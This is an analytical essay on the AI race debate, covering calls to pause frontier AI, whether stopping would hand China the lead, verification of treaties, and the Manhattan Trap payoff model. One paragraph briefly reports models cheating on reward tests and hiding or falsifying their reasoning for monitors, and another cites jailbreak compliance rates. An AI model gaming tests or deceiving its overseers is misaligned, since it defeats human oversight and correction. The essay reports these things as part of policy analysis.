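### Objections to blaming the race

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the criticism stung because the signatories included people who set the pace. The usual reply is that one company's pause would achieve little. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught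 up in the meantime, everyone might be less safe.

This explains why stopping alone is unattractive, but Sinofsky is right that it is possible. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. In August it said it would slow work on its GPT-6 Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). It released the model early in September. Companies can evidently survive short delays, though nobody knows how long a delay they could survive. The reply also doesn't excuse them from making the conditional pledge, because the pledge wouldn't require any company to stop alone. A joint pause might need government help, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, but a company can say publicly what it would do if the law allowed.

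Employees could make a similar pledge without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to leave capability work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory promise the same. Their names would stay secret until enough had signed up. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. AI researchers would risk their jobs, and those in the United States on work visas might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal also still lacks a safe way to check where someone works without alerting the employer.

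Others suspect the leading companies of using safety to keep rivals out. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. The suspicion is more plausible for some proposals than others. Compulsory testing is easier for a rich company to afford than for a newcomer, but a pause at the frontier would bind the leaders first, and smaller companies could keep working until they caught up. OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the theory well either. It signed a separate letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such efforts would suggest that OpenAI is trying to avoid rules for itself more than to shut others out.

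A more basic doubt is whether there is a race to AGI at all. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, Wilkins reported in 2025 that policy and technology scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came. They regarded talk of a race as a campaign to keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. Their forecast now looks poor, because by November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. David Krueger gave another answer, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, when he said that worries about human extinction go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The race can be real even if companies profit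 from talking about it, and the talk also gives them an excuse for not slowing down.

The strongest objection to the slogan is that a developer with no rivals could take every precaution it knew of and still build something it could not control. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot test this because it assumes that complete precautions always prevent disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not think such precautions exist yet. In a post quoted by Axios, he says the company is making a real effort but does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on course to find one. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%.

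Some of the difficulties Mills describes come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning them by cheating. Her sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. A monopolist using the same methods would have the same problems.

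Campaigners can reply that a developer without rivals could at least wait. In Carlsmith's terms, it could hold its capability frontier still while research extended its safety range. That helps only if researchers can make progress without stronger models, which Altman doubted in 2023, and only if the developer chooses to wait. A monopolist might not, because it would still have investors and its own ambitions. PauseAI's proposal for an agency to approve large training runs would constrain such a company, but a pledge between rivals would not apply to it.

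## Would stopping hand the lead to China?

Critics of the slogan often object that American companies would stop and Chinese ones would not. This objection holds only if three claims are all true: China would continue if the United States stopped, it would then take the lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.

Geoffrey Hinton shares the protesters' fear of extinction, but he did not sign the open letter of March 2023 because, he said that May, people in China would not stop if people in America did. The economist Christian Catalini raised a similar objection to the AI employees' statement of July 2026, asking "why would China wait?", as The Next Web reported. In a May 2025 interview, Vice-President JD Vance wondered whether the United States might pause, find that China had not, and end up enslaved to Chinese AI. The White House called its AI plan that July "Winning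 the Race". In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a Chinese lead would be worse. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. A government could also deploy a new military capability within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. The paper also reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with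 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since the tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation it wants would hold back its competitors. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the company's certainty to religious dogma. China already uses facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, so the worry about repression doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The jailbreak figures are less relevant because they show how easily people can misuse a model, which is little evidence of whether anyone could control a superintelligence. American companies don't know how to do that either.

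### A halt that includes China

The objection applies to a unilateral pause, which most of the protesters are not asking for. Trazzi's conditional pledge explicitly includes China and would not take effect if Chinese laboratories refused, so it could not hand China the lead.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a fuller proposal in July 2026. As Axios' *First look* describes it, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building stronger systems, but slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, wants them to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The proposal would not halt development. Kokotajlo admits that his audience will probably not listen.

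Under either scheme, China could overtake only by cheating or leaving the agreement. Neither scheme gives much reason to think China would join. The reply also doesn't cover Stop AI's wish to stop America first, or the emergency pause that Trazzi's group wanted in San Francisco.

Dario Amodei, who called for an international speed limit in September, supports a verified mutual slowdown but wants to negotiate from a position of strength. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposed denying chips to autocracies so that democracies could use their lead to build more carefully. Anthropic likewise argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. A large lead would give Washington more to bargain with, though Beijing might well suspect that an agreement would make its disadvantage permanent.

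### What inspectors could check

Any such agreement needs ways for each party to verify that the others are keeping it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic about this. With current methods, an attempt to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which are visible to satellites and use conspicuous amounts of electricity. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks. No single check would have to be perfect if a party trying to cheat had to get past all of them.

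Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Anthropic cites American charges against three people, including a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro, for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. Inspectors who visited only the known sites inside China would miss both the smuggled chips and the rented ones.

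Large training runs would also become harder to detect if developers could split them across many ordinary data centres, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge both possibilities. A treaty might therefore need to lower its training limit from time to time, and each reduction would subject more legitimate work to inspection.

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because it is hard for inspectors to confirm compliance without learning military secrets. Research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would stand out from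 civilian AI and nobody would yet rely on its product.

This is the weakest step in their case for verification. Companies now train frontier models for paying customers and use the same models to help design the next ones, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business until very late. Inspectors could avoid judging a company's intentions by enforcing a fixed limit on the size of training runs, as PauseAI proposes. But they would also have to watch how companies used their existing models, since AI research can continue without a large new run.

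### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. China calls it the "AI Dialogue" in its announcement.

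*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed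 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the summit, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Given this record, it is hard to be confident that China would refuse to stop. In Shenzhen, it was Trump who rejected shared limits. But Xi gave up nothing by appealing for coordination, and he may like rules that slow the country in the lead. Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a verified halt, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept one.

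### Could the United States slow down alone?

If American models are far enough ahead, the United States could slow down for a while without China's agreement. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", but warned that such estimates are uncertain. It thought the lead could be 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *America First*, a blog post about the employees' statement, also describes Chinese models as only months behind.

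The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That should slow any Chinese attempt to pull ahead, although the real disadvantage is smaller than this because China also gets computing power from smuggled chips and overseas data centres.

*America First* argues that the United States might not need a treaty. If Chinese companies make progress largely by copying American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. They could catch up with the last model they had access to, but would then have nothing better to copy. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

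Reuters looked for evidence of copying in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

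Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and gave equal prominence to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for powerful chips. None of these sources quantifies distillation's contribution.

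If American developers stopped, how soon Chinese companies caught up would depend on how much they rely on new American models. Suppose the American lead is six months. Chinese companies would catch up in six months at their present pace, or in a year if losing access to those models halved it. They would never overtake if all their progress depended on copying, but the disputed evidence gives little support for that assumption.

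A short American slowdown therefore seems unlikely to hand China the lead, though the six months that the 2023 letter asked for would be near the limit. A permanent American halt would be much riskier, because it would probably let China overtake eventually and would do nothing to make a Chinese lead less harmful.

The dispute also creates a difficulty for those who cite China as a reason to race, because the more Chinese companies depend on distillation, the longer the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Anthropic says China is close behind because of talent as well as distillation and evasion of the chip controls, so its position is not contradictory. But if the company treats copying as decisive when asking for tighter controls, it has to give copying the same weight when considering a slowdown.

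American companies could also keep their best models private while continuing to improve them, which would leave Chinese developers nothing new to copy. *America First* describes this as a possible way to slow the advance of publicly available models and preserve the American lead, though it would not stop the race.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman question whether winning the race would protect the winner. Futerman is almost certainly the Oxford student who argued with Sam Altman at University College London in 2023, since the full name and university match, although the paper does not mention the protest.

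The case for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. Critics argue that this gives the rival good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The project would be hard to keep secret because its data centres are so visible. If spies could steal the research, the leader would lose much of its advantage. Otherwise, the rival might turn to force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

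A project that escaped attack could still lose control of its system. A superintelligence would probably have to improve very suddenly to overpower every other military and AI system, which would leave its makers little time to develop ways to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over China, so an American victory might end the American democracy that many supporters of racing want to protect.

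Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The two-company example had the same structure when danger made racing alone less attractive. The table uses the paper's numbers, with the American payoff first, but swaps the payoffs for a lone racer and its rival. On the usual reading, the order printed in the paper would contradict its own argument.

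| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States believes China will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, about 11%. Even fairly poor verification could provide that much confidence.

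The result depends on the value of 0 that the paper assigns to a country that holds back while its rival races. That is only slightly worse than the 1 it assigns to a race between both. The small gap is odd, because the paper treats falling under an adversary's power as one of the worst things that can happen to a state. If the figure were −50, the United States would need to be about 86% confident that China was holding back before holding back itself. It would still prefer a joint halt to a race, but inspections would have to be much more reliable. The fear of a Chinese lead therefore makes an agreement harder to reach but doesn't rule one out.

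In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so a government concerned only with national survival would race. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, whose institute organised the 2023 letter, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the campaigners' own research.

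These arguments apply most directly to the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it. They are weaker against people who want a lead in AI systems short of superintelligence. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which better hacking or surveillance tools would matter even if nobody built a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their case therefore supports ControlAI's narrower ban better than it supports a halt to all frontier training.

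Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Anthropic about whether a large lead is safe. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and leave more time for precautions, but they think a rival who is certain to lose may strike early, while one who still hopes to win has less reason to attack. On their view, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants could be dangerous if Beijing believed that superintelligence was close.

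### Is China running the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, doubts in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. If American leaders act on the mistaken belief that they are in a race with China, China may start racing in response.

Some evidence on Chinese policy fits his view. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation so that manufacturers can use AI cheaply. Anthropic, which takes the Chinese threat very seriously, also says the Chinese government gives high priority to robotics and to spreading AI through the economy. China might therefore have less to lose from a halt at the frontier than Americans suppose, because its factories could keep using existing models.

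Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, named superintelligence as the company's goal in September 2025. Anthropic regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. The Chinese government has also put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It could back a push for superintelligence later, especially if it saw the Americans getting close.

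Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument weakens the claim that China would overtake, since a government that isn't aiming for superintelligence is less likely to rush ahead when its rival stops. It gives less reason to think that Chinese companies would stop if American ones did. It also doesn't remove the worry about repression, because police can use cheap models that are some way behind the frontier.
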